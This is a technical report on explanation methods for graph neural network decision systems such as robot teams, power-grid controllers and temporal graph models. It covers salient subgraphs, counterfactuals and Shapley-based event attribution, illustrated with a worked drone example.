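# Explaining graph-based sequential decision systems: salient subgraphs, influential time steps, action rationales and how they are tested

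## Graph-based decision systems and what their explanations claim

A graph is a set of nodes linked in pairs by edges. Robots within radio range of one another form a graph, as do the substations and lines of a power grid. A graph-based sequential decision system is a learned program that takes a graph as input and acts on it step by step, with each action changing the situation for the next. Engineers train such systems to steer robot teams and prevent power blackouts. Developers also link language-model agents into teams whose message routes form a graph.

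A trained network outputs an action without giving a reason for it, so researchers write explanation methods, which are separate procedures that examine a decision and return an explanation signal. The signal may be a salient subgraph, meaning the nodes and edges that the method marks as responsible for an output. It may be a set of influential time steps, the moments the method marks as having decided how a run ended. Or it may be an action rationale, which is a reason given in words, as a path through a graph, or as a rule. It is harder to know whether a signal is right than to produce one, partly because "right" can mean several things.

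### Message passing

Most of these systems contain a graph neural network (GNN), which updates its description of each node from messages that the node's neighbours send. Each node i starts with a vector h_i, a list of numbers that for a robot might encode position, speed and sensor readings. One round of message passing replaces it with

h_i′ = Σ_j a_ij W h_j

where the sum runs over the neighbours j of node i, usually with i itself among them. W is a learned matrix, the same for every node, that transforms each vector before it enters the sum. The attention weight a_ij is a number that scales the message from j to i, and the network computes it afresh for each pair and each input. Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination*, use a layer of this form in policies for robot teams. Earlier designs set the weights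 from the number of neighbours alone, which amounts to assuming that all neighbours have about the same influence.

After two stacked rounds, a node's vector also carries information from its neighbours' neighbours. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* (Cuzin-Rambaud, Matignon and Morge, 2026) counts this among the main attractions of GNNs for robots with short-range radios. It also makes a robot's decisions harder to explain, because the robot may act on information from another robot that it cannot contact directly.

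### Policies, returns and value functions

A policy π is a function that maps what an agent observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a numerical reward after each action, and training adjusts the policy to collect more reward. An episode is one run of the task from start to end, and its total reward is the return. Many methods discount later rewards, so the return becomes r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

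V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. Suppose the return is 1 if a mission succeeds and 0 if it fails. If Q is 0.8 for going left and 0.3 for going right, and the policy goes left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, then V is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75.

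Both functions are averages over everything that could still happen. A mission with V = 0.75 can fail, and the 0.75 doesn't help explain why that particular run failed. In *AIRS*, a method for finding critical steps, Yu, Guo and colleagues raise this objection to earlier methods that ranked moments by the value function.

### Four kinds of system

Robot teams fit the description most directly. In *NeuroMesh* (2026), Zhou, Shetye and colleagues ran learned models on real aerial and ground robots, using three robots for perception and control and five for dividing up tasks. Each robot encodes its own observation as a vector, exchanges vectors with its neighbours, aggregates those it receives and decodes the result into an output such as a steering command. Kailas and colleagues simulated a harder task, "blind navigation", in which each robot observes only its own position, velocity and goal.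 The robots cannot sense each other, so they must rely on messages to avoid collisions.

A power-grid controller works on a graph of equipment. Fabrizio, Losapio and colleagues describe the standard simulated task in *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Every five minutes, the controller may rearrange the connections inside one substation, and a substation with N elements allows up to 2^N arrangements. An overloaded line disconnects, which can push current onto other lines and end the episode early in a blackout. The score is the number of steps survived, up to a maximum of 8,064 (four weeks). Communication networks are also modelled as graphs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the edges represent radio interference, communication links or shared users.

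Designers can represent the same power grid as different graphs. Degenkolb, Huang and Schäfer (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control*, trained the same kind of controller on ten graphs of one grid. The controller survived 96.7% of test episodes with a compact graph, whose nodes are busbars (the conductors inside a substation to which equipment attaches) and whose edges are power lines, and 86.7% with a graph that gives every generator, load and line its own node. The choice of graph also limits explanations, because a salient subgraph can contain only the nodes and edges the designer chose. A power line, for example, is an edge in the first of these graphs and a node in the second.

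Temporal graph models deal with graphs that change over time. *Temporal Graph Networks for Deep Learning on Dynamic Graphs* (Rossi, Chamberlain and colleagues, 2020) represents such a graph as a sequence of timed events, each an interaction between two nodes, such as a purchase, a message or a contact between two people. The usual task is to predict whether nodes u and v will interact at time t. Such a model does not make decisions, since it has no actions to choose from and receives no reward. Its output has an effect only if another system, such as a recommender, acts on it.

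Its explanation methods are still relevant here because decision systems present the same problem of tracing an output back to past events. *ST-TGExplainer* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as the subset of past interactions that drives a prediction. *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) looks for whole chains of events, such as the contacts along which an infection travelled. Many robot policies keep a record of what they have observed, so a message from fifty steps ago may still affect the present action, and an explanation has to trace the action back to that message.

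In a team of language-model agents, the nodes are whole models and the messages are text. *HELENA* (2026) formally defines each node as having an underlying model, a role and a memory, and producing its output from the user's query, its own memory and the inputs from its incoming edges. Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, built teams of up to 17 agents that reconstruct a program from its executable and its documentation. A lead agent hands out subtasks and collects reports. In most of their experiments the workers cannot message one another, so the graph is a star with the lead at its centre. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era*, treat such communication routes as partly determining behaviour, because they fix which information can reach which agent. Explanation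 methods usually have no learned weight a_ij between two agents to read, but the text of the messages can be inspected.

### A drone that turns left

The rest of this report uses a small invented example. Drone A is flying with drones B, C and D towards a target and must choose the left or right route at a fork. The first number in each drone's vector is 1 if the drone sees an obstacle on the left route, and the second is 1 if it sees one on the right. A and D see nothing, so their vectors are (0, 0). B sees an obstacle on the right, (0, 1), and C sees one on the left, (1, 0). For simplicity, let W leave vectors unchanged, and let A's attention weights be 0.1 for itself, 0.5 for B, 0.1 for C and 0.3 for D. One round of message passing gives A the vector (0.1, 0.5). The policy takes the route with the lower number, so A goes left.

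An operator who watches this could ask which messages mattered, when the mission was decided, and why A went left. A salient subgraph answers the first question, an influential time step the second, and a rationale the third. Answering one does not answer the others. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that rewrites malware step by step until it evades a detector. A subgraph of the program's call graph can explain why the agent made a given edit, but it gives little insight into why the finished program escaped detection. To understand that, an analyst needs to know which edits were critical. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) similarly sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of interactions or the policy as a whole. In language-model teams, the question of when the outcome was decided often becomes a search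 for the decisive error, which *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as a step whose correction would have made the failed run succeed.

Attention weights alone can give a misleading answer to the question about messages. In the example, D has the second-highest weight, 0.3, but adds nothing to the sum because its message is all zeros. C has a third of that weight and adds more.

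A better approach is to change the messages and see what A does. Without B's message, the vector becomes (0.1, 0) and A goes right, so B's message is necessary for the left turn. With only B's message, the vector is (0, 0.5) and A still goes left, so B's message is also sufficient. Kailas and colleagues measure necessity with Fid+, where higher scores are better, and sufficiency with Fid−, where lower scores are better.

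A message can be sufficient or necessary without being both. Suppose that D had also seen the obstacle on the right, with the same weights. The vector is then (0.1, 0.8). Without B it is (0.1, 0.3), and A still goes left, so B's message is sufficient but no longer necessary. D's message alone is also sufficient, so the same turn has two different sufficient explanations. If the policy also required the second number to exceed the first by at least 0.6 before going left, A would need both messages, so each would be necessary but neither would be sufficient.

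### Used, decisive or convincing

"A went left because of B's message" can mean that A's policy used the message, that the mission depended on it, or that a person would accept it as a good reason. People often conflate these claims when arguing about explanations, but each needs its own evidence.

Whether the policy used the message is a question of faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model used to produce its output. Watching the policy's behaviour does not settle this, because two policies can take the same action using different information. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving vehicle at a junction where a road sign shows a direction and a distance. One version of the vehicle follows the direction and ignores the distance. Another turns right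 if the direction is right or if the distance is ten miles. When the sign shows right and ten miles, both versions turn right.

Beechey and colleagues then compute Shapley values, which measure how much each piece of information changes the probability of a right turn, averaged over the orders in which the pieces could become known. Both vehicles choose at random when they can see neither piece. For the vehicle that ignores distance, the direction scores 0.5 and the distance 0. For the other vehicle, each scores 0.25. The scores differ only because the vehicles would act differently with part of the sign hidden, so their accuracy depends on what is assumed about that case. Any method that explains a decision by hiding inputs has to make such an assumption.

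The junction example also shows that an agent can use an input that has no effect on the outcome. Both turnings lead to the destination by routes of equal length, so the sign determines which way the vehicle turns but not how far it travels. Similarly, B's message could change A's turn without changing the mission's result. A gust of wind, by contrast, can determine the result without ever entering A's input. A salient subgraph for a single action normally supports a claim about what the agent used, while an influential time step normally supports one about what affected the outcome. Value functions do not automatically link the two. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), dividing V among the inputs explains V as a predictor of return, but not what the agent does or how well it performs.

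A plausible explanation is one that people find convincing because it matches the reason they expect. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers were confusing plausibility with faithfulness, and that this was dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is persuasive but wrong about the model, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. For the drones, "A turned left to avoid the obstacle that B reported" sounds sensible whether or not B's message affected the turn.

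Jacovi and Goldberg also reject asking people to grade explanations for faithfulness, arguing that people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions because the punctuation marks would warn them of errors, even though the highlights bear no relation to how the model reached its answer.

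They proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies the model and will therefore be wrong about it somewhere. How to measure that degree is still an unsolved problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes current practice as a set of proxies, each with its own assumptions, whose results can vary across tasks and models.

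## Finding the subgraph behind a single decision

A graph with M edges has 2^M possible subgraphs. Drone A receives three messages from its teammates, so there are only eight subsets to check, but a molecule with 30 bonds has more than a billion. Methods for finding a salient subgraph therefore differ mainly in how they shorten the search and how they score a candidate.

Researchers developed most of the basic methods between 2019 and 2022, and several are still common baselines. In 2025, Kailas and colleagues applied three of them to robot teams: GNNExplainer, GraphMask and a direct read-out of attention weights. CF-GNNExplainer (2021) and *ATEX-CF* (2026) both look for a change that would flip the output, and *ATEX-CF* still includes the older method in its comparison.

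### Fitting a soft mask to one decision

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, turned the search into a problem that gradient descent can handle. They start from a node's computation graph, which contains every node and edge whose messages can reach it in the network's rounds of message passing. Nothing outside that graph can affect the output. Inside it, they look for the subgraph G_S, with node features X_S, that has the highest mutual information with the output Y:

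mutual information = H(Y) − H(Y | G_S, X_S)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one outcome is certain. The trained network is fixed, so H(Y) is constant, and maximising the mutual information means minimising the second term. The method therefore looks for a small subgraph that, as the network's only input, leaves little uncertainty about the output. To explain why the network chose a particular output y, Ying and colleagues replace the entropy with −log P(y), which is small when the network gives y a high probability.

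To avoid testing subgraphs one at a time, GNNExplainer allows each edge to be partly present. It gives edge (i, j) an adjustable number M_ij, and the sigmoid function σ converts that number to a value between 0 and 1. The resulting soft mask σ(M) multiplies the graph's adjacency matrix A, a table with a 1 for every linked pair of nodes. The loss is

−log P(y | A ⊙ σ(M), X) + λ₁ · (sum of the mask values) + λ₂ · (sum of their entropies)

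where ⊙ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. The second term penalises large explanations. The third is highest for mask values of 0.5, so it pushes each edge towards fully present or fully absent.

The method then repeatedly runs the GNN on the masked graph, computes the loss, works out how a small change in each M_ij would change that loss, and adjusts the mask to reduce it. The GNN's weights stay fixed. At the end, a threshold removes the edges with low mask values. The user chooses how many edges to keep, and Ying and colleagues set the limit at 10 for their real datasets. A second mask can select node features in the same way.

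Ying and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the derivation. Their step from random subgraphs to one averaged mask assumes that the objective is convex, which isn't true for neural networks. They relied on experiments to show that the loop still finds good explanations.

### Hard masks and hindsight bias

A low score in a soft mask does not guarantee that the network ignored the edge, because even a faint message can carry information. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, therefore proposed GraphMask, which makes a yes-or-no choice for every edge in every layer. A gate z determines what happens to a message m:

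new message = z · m + (1 − z) · b

If z is 1, the message stays. If z is 0, a learned baseline vector b takes its place. GraphMask substitutes b because a GNN trained on nodes with many neighbours can become unstable when most of them disappear. The method looks for the fewest open gates that satisfy

D[f(G) ‖ f(G_S)] ≤ β

where D measures the difference between the original and masked outputs, and β is the largest difference the user will accept. A yes-or-no gate has no useful gradient, so during training the gates come from a probability distribution that can produce exact zeros but still changes smoothly with its parameters.

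Schlichtkrull and colleagues also objected to fitting a new mask for every decision. In their test, a GNN received a star-shaped graph with 6 to 12 coloured edges and had to determine whether one colour outnumbered another. It answered every example correctly, which requires counting both colours, so a faithful explanation contains all edges of both. GNNExplainer recovered only 16.8% of them. A single edge of the winning colour is enough to reproduce the answer "more black than blue", so the size penalty removed the rest. Schlichtkrull and colleagues call this hindsight bias, because the search finds a small subgraph that could have produced the output instead of the edges the GNN actually used.

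GraphMask had the same problem when its gates were fitted separately for each example, recovering 26.2% of the relevant edges. GraphMask then trained one small network to set the gates for all examples. The network's inputs were the vectors of the two nodes and the message between them, so it had no access to the final answer and could not predict which edges would be redundant. This version recovered all the relevant edges, with 98.8% precision.

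The cause seems to be the search for a smallest subset, not just working on one example at a time. Integrated gradients, which scores each input by adding up gradients as the input moves from a baseline to its actual value, also treats examples separately, yet it recovered 93.5% of the relevant edges at 88.3% precision.

Results were similar for a real question-answering model. Removing all edges in its bottom layer reduced accuracy by 26%, compared with 7% for the top layer, yet GNNExplainer assigned the bottom layer 4.3% of its total score. GraphMask's shared gates kept 27% of all edges, mostly in the bottom layer, and accuracy fell by only 0.4%.

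### Two masks for the drone

The difference between soft and hard masks can be seen in the version of the drone example where B and D both see the obstacle on the right. A's vector is (0.1, 0.8). The messages from B and D push A left, and C's message pushes it right. Suppose A goes left with probability σ(10(r − l)), where l and r are the first and second numbers in its vector. With every message present, that probability is 0.999.

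A soft mask gives the messages strengths m_B, m_C and m_D, which makes r − l equal to 0.5m_B + 0.3m_D − 0.1m_C. Leaving out the entropy penalty, the best mask depends on the size penalty λ as follows:

| λ | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 0.03 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The policy and the messages are identical in all three rows. D's score falls from 1 to 0 only because the person running the method chose a higher penalty. C's message did change A's vector, but C scores 0 in every row because removing it makes a left turn more likely.

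A hard mask fitted to this one decision keeps the smallest set of messages that holds the probability within a set tolerance of 0.999. At a tolerance of 0.01, it keeps only B, which gives 0.993. At 0.05, it could keep either B or D, because D alone gives 0.953. At 0.001, it keeps both B and D.

With a penalty and a tolerance of 0.01, the soft mask would show an operator that D contributed a little, and the hard mask would show that B was enough. Neither would show that A would also have gone left on D's message alone.

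GraphMask's shared gates would probably keep B, C and D, because the gate for D's message cannot depend on what B sent, and D may be the only drone to report an obstacle on other flights. This explanation is closest to what the policy computed, but it is also the longest and does not show the operator which messages pushed A left.

### Reading attention weights and predicting masks

Reading attention weights requires no search, because a graph attention network has already computed a weight for every message. The "Attention Explainer" that Kailas and colleagues tested reports those weights. Ying and colleagues objected that an edge has the same weight whichever node's output is being explained, although it may matter for one node and not for another. In a network with several layers, each edge also has several weights, which Ying and colleagues had to average.

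These objections are weak against policies with a single attention layer, like those of Kailas and colleagues, because the weight on B's message to A affects only A. The remaining problem is that a message can have a high weight and add nothing to the sum, as with D's empty message.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues found a related problem in a model that labels the roles of words in a sentence and multiplies each message by a learned gate. They dropped the messages whose gate values were more than one standard deviation below the mean. This removed 42% of the edges and lowered the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 16.1%. GraphMask removed 96% of the messages and lowered F1 by 0.62%. Its learned baseline may account for part of the difference, but the first result alone shows that the model needed many messages with low gate values.

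GNNExplainer has the opposite problem: it has to run its loop again for every decision. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, introduced PGExplainer, which trains a small neural network once to predict the masks. To explain the output at node v, it computes a score for each edge:

ω_ij = MLP([z_i; z_j; z_v])

MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network, and z_i, z_j and z_v are the trained GNN's final vectors for the edge's two ends and for v. The probability that the edge belongs to the explanation is σ(ω_ij). During training, PGExplainer draws random masks using

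e_ij = σ((log ε − log(1 − ε) + ω_ij) / τ)

where ε is a random number between 0 and 1. A low temperature τ pushes the mask values towards 0 or 1, while the formula stays smooth enough for gradient descent. The training compares the GNN's output on each masked graph with its original output and adjusts the small network to bring them closer.

Once trained, PGExplainer can explain new graphs without further fitting, and Luo and colleagues found it up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer. Like GraphMask, it shares one network across examples, but that network's inputs already contain the results of every round of message passing, so it lacks GraphMask's safeguard against hindsight bias.

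### Why edges cannot be scored one at a time

PGExplainer also assumes that each edge is included in the explanation independently of the others. This can cause problems when messages interact, as in the drone example. When B and D both report the obstacle, removing one message at a time gives each a score of zero, because the other is enough. Under the stricter policy, which goes left only if r exceeds l by at least 0.6, keeping only one message at a time gives each a score of zero, because A needs both.

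Wang, Wu and colleagues (*Reinforced Causal Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, 2022) use the example of a molecule that a GNN classified as mutagenic (mutation-causing). A gradient-based method ranked a nitrogen–carbon bond first. Such bonds often sit next to a nitro group, one nitrogen atom with two oxygen atoms, which is the likelier cause of the mutagenicity. When the GNN received only the nitrogen–carbon bond, it gave the molecule a 0.31 probability of being mutagenic, and adding a carbon–carbon bond raised this to 0.35. A single nitrogen–oxygen bond gave 0.72, and two gave 0.95.

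These numbers show that the top-ranked bond was a poor explanation. They are weaker evidence that the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds depend on each other, because showing that would also require scoring the second bond alone. The drone policy with the 0.6 margin is a clearer case of such dependence.

Wang and colleagues' method, RC-Explainer, starts with an empty subgraph and adds one edge at a time. It estimates the causal effect of edge e by comparing the GNN's output with and without e, given the edges already chosen:

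effect = p(y | G) · log [p(y | chosen edges and e) / p(y | chosen edges)]

If p(y | G) is 1, the second nitrogen–oxygen bond has an effect of log(0.95/0.72), or 0.28. The carbon–carbon bond, added after the nitrogen–carbon bond, has an effect of 0.12. The reward for choosing an edge is its effect plus 1 if the GNN now gives its original answer, or minus 1 if it does not, so the reward is 1.28 for the nitrogen–oxygen bond and −0.88 for the carbon–carbon bond.

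Trying every remaining edge at every step would be slow on large graphs, so RC-Explainer trains a policy network to choose the next edge, raising the probability of choices that led to high rewards. It uses reinforcement learning only to build the explanation, with unfinished explanations as states and edge additions as actions. The GNN it explains is an ordinary classifier. Even if that GNN were a drone's policy, RC-Explainer's steps would not correspond to moments in the mission.

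When Wang and colleagues kept only 10% of each molecule's edges, the GNN's prediction matched its original one 98.6% of the time with edges chosen by RC-Explainer and 60.7% with edges chosen by GNNExplainer. The comparison somewhat favours RC-Explainer because its reward includes a bonus for recovering the original prediction. RC-Explainer took about a quarter of GNNExplainer's time per molecule, but eleven times as long on Reddit discussion graphs, which average almost 600 edges. Wang and colleagues also warn that a few isolated edges are unlike the graphs the GNN was trained on, which can make the estimated effects unreliable.

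RC-Explainer's training rewards each choice only for its immediate result. An edge that becomes useful once another edge is added may therefore earn little credit if it is chosen first, as B's message would under the 0.6 margin. *Reinforcement Learning Enhanced Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (Shan, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that gives the reward only when the subgraph is complete. To judge an intermediate step, it completes the subgraph in several ways and averages the results. It adds only neighbours of the nodes already chosen, so the subgraph is always connected and shows possible routes for the messages.

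Another solution is to score whole subgraphs. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, do this in SubgraphX with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique familiar from game-playing programs. The root of the tree is the full graph, each branch removes nodes, and a path ends when the remaining subgraph is small enough. At each fork, the search takes the branch with the highest value of

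Q + λR · √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this branch)

where Q is the average score of the subgraphs the search has reached through that branch, and R is the score of the subgraph immediately after the removal. The second term favours branches with few visits, so early searches explore widely and later ones return to what has worked.

The score is a Shapley value, with the whole candidate subgraph G_i treated as one player and every node outside it as another:

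φ(G_i) = weighted average over coalitions S of [f(S ∪ G_i) − f(S)]

Suppose f is 1 if the drone goes left and 0 otherwise, under the policy with the 0.6 margin. B's and D's messages each have a Shapley value of 0.5, because each changes f only when the other is present. If the two messages are treated as one player, that player has a value of 1.

Computing this exactly would require evaluating every coalition, so SubgraphX considers only nodes within the GNN's message-passing range and samples coalitions among them. The search can still take a lot of computation, and according to *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2022), it is unusable on large graphs because the search tree grows exponentially. This is less of a problem for a team of five drones than for a power grid.

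### The smallest edit that flips the decision

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the input that would have led to a different output. Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2021), in *CF-GNNExplainer*, search for the fewest edges whose removal has that effect. Their method starts with every edge present and gives each one an adjustable number. A sigmoid followed by a threshold at 0.5 turns these numbers into a table P of zeros and ones, where a zero deletes the edge. The loss is

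L = L_pred + β · L_dist

L_dist counts the deleted edges. L_pred pushes the GNN away from its original output and becomes zero once the output has changed. After each round, the method checks whether the output has changed, and it keeps the smallest set of deletions that changed it.

When B and D both report the obstacle on the right, the smallest such set contains both messages, since A turns right only if both are missing. A mask used to find a sufficient subgraph can keep only B's message. With the 0.6 margin, a sufficient subgraph needs both messages, but deleting either one stops A from going left.

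CF-GNNExplainer does not require the user to choose the explanation's size in advance, unlike most methods that return a sufficient subgraph. Lucic and colleagues tested it on three artificial datasets in which each node's label depends on whether it belongs to a planted shape, such as a ring or a grid. It removed fewer than three edges on average, with an accuracy of at least 94%.

Deleting edges cannot show what would have happened if a missing message had arrived. For example, drone A might have turned right if it had been linked to a fifth drone that warned it about the left route. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) argues that explanations that add edges can also be useful, and *ATEX-CF* uses techniques from adversarial attacks to choose both additions and deletions. According to *ATEX-CF*, deletion still dominates counterfactual research.

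A method that adds edges needs a way to determine which new edges are realistic. *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes an earlier method, C2Explainer, as limited because it can add only edges from a predefined larger graph. This restriction could be an advantage for drones, because adding a link between two drones outside radio range would not show the operator what could have happened.

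### Networks that select their own subgraph

The methods above examine a network after training. A self-explainable GNN instead selects a subgraph as part of making its prediction. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, write such a network as

f(G) = g(e(G))

The extractor e takes the whole graph and gives each node or edge a relevance score between 0 and 1. It keeps those that score above a threshold, or the k with the highest scores. The classifier g makes its prediction from this subgraph. Azzolin and colleagues call an extractor "hard" if its scores take only two values, 1 and a fixed lower value r, which may be 0. Current designs include GSAT and SMGNN, as well as DIR, which keeps a fixed fraction of the nodes.

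*Self-Interpretable Subgraph Neural Network with Deep Reinforcement Walk Exploration* (Huang and Kasai, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a subgraph extractor that walks from node to node. A second network makes the prediction from the nodes along the walk. The reward for each step is the resulting fall in the second network's loss, and training alternates between the two networks. The next node must be a neighbour of the current one, so the extractor has fewer options to consider than if it could expand from anywhere on the subgraph's boundary.

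A self-explainable design must be built in before training, so it cannot explain a policy that is already flying drones. If engineers built drone A this way, e might pass on only B's message, and g would choose left from the vector (0, 0.5). The messages from C and D could not reach g directly, but e would have used them when selecting B's message, so they could still have influenced the turn. In a degenerate explanation, the selected subgraph encodes the answer but is unrelated to how the network found it.

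## Finding the past interactions a temporal graph model relied on

In a temporal graph, drone B may contact drone A fifty times, and each contact can affect the model differently. An explanation must therefore pick out particular events. Some of these may be old, because many temporal graph models store a summary of each node's history.

### How an old event reaches the output

The methods below mostly explain models of the kind that Rossi and colleagues introduced, in which every node has a node memory, a vector that the model updates at each of the node's events. When nodes u and v interact, the model computes a message for each of them. The message for u is

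m_u = message(s_u, s_v, x, Δt)

where s_u and s_v are the two memories before the event, x holds the event's features, and Δt is the time since u's last update. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network that mixes old and new information, then updates u's memory:

new s_u = (1 − g) ⊙ s_u + g ⊙ c

The GRU computes a candidate c and a gate g from the message and the old memory. The candidate is a proposed new memory, and the gate contains numbers between 0 and 1. Where g is 0, the old value stays, and where g is 1, the candidate replaces it.

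The model processes events in batches, and every message in a batch uses the memories from before that batch. If D contacts C and C contacts B within one batch, D's information cannot reach B until a later contact.

To make a prediction, the model turns the memories into final node vectors in an embedding step. This step may copy each memory unchanged or combine it with the memories of recent neighbours and the features of recent events. A decoder, usually a small neural network, then converts the final vectors into the output.

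An event can thus affect the output by two routes. On the direct route, the embedding step uses the features of a recent, nearby event. On the memory route, the event changes a node's memory, and later events pass that change on to other nodes. An event that happened long ago or far away in the graph can affect the output only by the memory route.

### Three events worked by hand

Suppose a model predicts whether drone A will turn left, and a report of an obstacle on the right reaches A through three events. D contacts C (event 1), C contacts B (event 2), and B contacts A (event 3). The events have features of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, and each is in its own batch. For simplicity, each memory is one number that starts at 0, only the receiving drone updates its memory, g is always 0.5, and the candidate is the sender's memory plus the event's feature.

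After event 1, C's memory is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. After event 2, B's memory is 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.2) = 0.3. After event 3, A's memory is 0.5 × (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.2. The embedding step adds half the feature of A's latest event, 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the output is 0.25. A higher output means a left turn is more likely.

Rerunning the model gives 0.15 without event 1, 0.10 without event 2, and 0 without event 3. All three events affect the output, but a method that holds A's memory at 0.2 and varies only what the embedding step reads can detect only the 0.05 that event 3 contributes directly. The other 80% of the output comes from the fixed memory.

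### Searching among recent events

TGNNExplainer (Xia and colleagues, 2023) adapts the tree search that SubgraphX uses on static graphs. As Xiong and colleagues describe it, the search starts from a fixed number of recent neighbouring events, 25 by default, and removes them one at a time until the set reaches a target size. It scores each set by how well it preserves the model's prediction. A small network trained beforehand, called the navigator, estimates which events are important and guides the search towards promising removals.

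This search can find only events in its starting set, which by default contains the closest events within two hops of the target. In the drone example, event 1 is three hops from A, so the default set would exclude it.

TempME (Chen and Ying, 2023) explains predictions using temporal motifs, which are small patterns of events that recur in the graph. It samples motifs around the prediction and trains a network to score them, using the information bottleneck principle to find a small set that still leads the model to a similar prediction. The motif extraction and training take hours, but each explanation then takes about a second.

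Results for TempME need some caution because its public code is incomplete. Xiong and colleagues left TempME out of their experiments for that reason. Sussek and Heindorf (2026), in *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values*, had to rebuild its preprocessing from lines its developers had commented out.

Some temporal models read a series of snapshots, each showing the whole graph during one time slot, rather than single events. *GRExplainer* (Li, Wang and Yan, 2025) handles both kinds of input by first turning the graph around the prediction into a sequence of nodes. For a snapshot, the sequence comes from a breadth-first search, which visits a starting node, then its neighbours, then their neighbours. For a stream of events, the nodes appear in order of time.

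A recurrent network then builds the explanation along this sequence. One part tracks the subgraph so far, and another predicts which earlier nodes each new node should connect to. GRExplainer keeps a predicted edge only if it exists in the original graph. Each node can connect to at most M of its predecessors, so the amount of computation grows with M times the number of nodes, which is usually far smaller than the number of events. On a dataset of students using online courses, putting the nodes in time order cut the running time for a memory-based model from 3,129 to 885 seconds.

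Li and colleagues intend the training to keep the subgraph small and the model's prediction close to the original. However, the loss they print falls as the two predictions move apart, so the sign is worth checking before reimplementing the method.

Their largest reported gain is also less impressive than it looks, because almost any improvement on a score near zero is a large percentage. On the same course data, GRExplainer improved a necessity score from 0.005 to 1.777, a gain of 35,440%. A score of 1.777 is too large to be a change in probability, so the comparison must use the model's raw outputs. GRExplainer led on that score for all three event datasets, but its explanations were hardly more connected than TGNNExplainer's (−4.644 versus −4.655) in the one event-based setting where Li and colleagues compared them.

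### Dividing the credit among events and their features

Sussek and Heindorf apply Shapley values to temporal graphs. Their Event Explainer treats every event near the target as a player. The value of a set of events S is

val(S) = f(S kept, other events replaced) − f(all events replaced)

where f is the model's output. The replacement is an "average event" between the same two nodes, with mean features and a typical time gap. It keeps the graph connected, which avoids the unfamiliar inputs that deletion can create. It also leaves some information in place, since the model can still detect that the two nodes interacted.

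The Event Explainer uses KernelSHAP to avoid running the model on every possible set. KernelSHAP tries a sample of sets and fits a weighted linear formula to the results, and the formula's coefficients are the estimated Shapley values. A negative value means that an event made the prediction less likely, information that TempME and TGNNExplainer do not provide.

In the drone example, the Shapley values for events 1, 2 and 3 are 0.03, 0.06 and 0.16, provided that absent events are removed and the memories are recomputed for every set. Event 3 has the highest value because the other two have no effect on A without it. Event 1 has the lowest, although it carried the original report, because it affects A only when both later events are present. Sussek and Heindorf do not specify whether they recompute memories when they mask events. If the memories stay fixed, the values cover only the direct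 route. This does not matter for most of their experiments, which used TGAT, a model without node memory.

Their Feature Explainer divides each event's score further. The players are now the event's individual features, its timestamp and the features of its source node. An event in the Wikipedia data has 172 features and therefore 174 players. Ordinary Shapley values for so many players would be expensive, and those belonging to one event would not necessarily add up to that event's own score. Owen values, a version of Shapley values for players who belong to groups, do add up in this way:

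sum of the Owen values of an event's features = Shapley value of the event

The Feature Explainer estimates each feature's contribution by treating the event's Shapley value as the outcome of a smaller game. It replaces some of the event's features with their averages, estimates what the event's Shapley value would then be, and repeats this for many combinations of features.

The extra detail helped Sussek and Heindorf find a fault. They trained TGAT to predict the current time from events whose time gaps were always 1. The model is meant to use only time gaps, so this should have been impossible, but it succeeded. The Owen values pointed to a node with no earlier neighbours. The code adds placeholder events for such nodes and gives them a timestamp of zero, so their time gaps revealed the current time.

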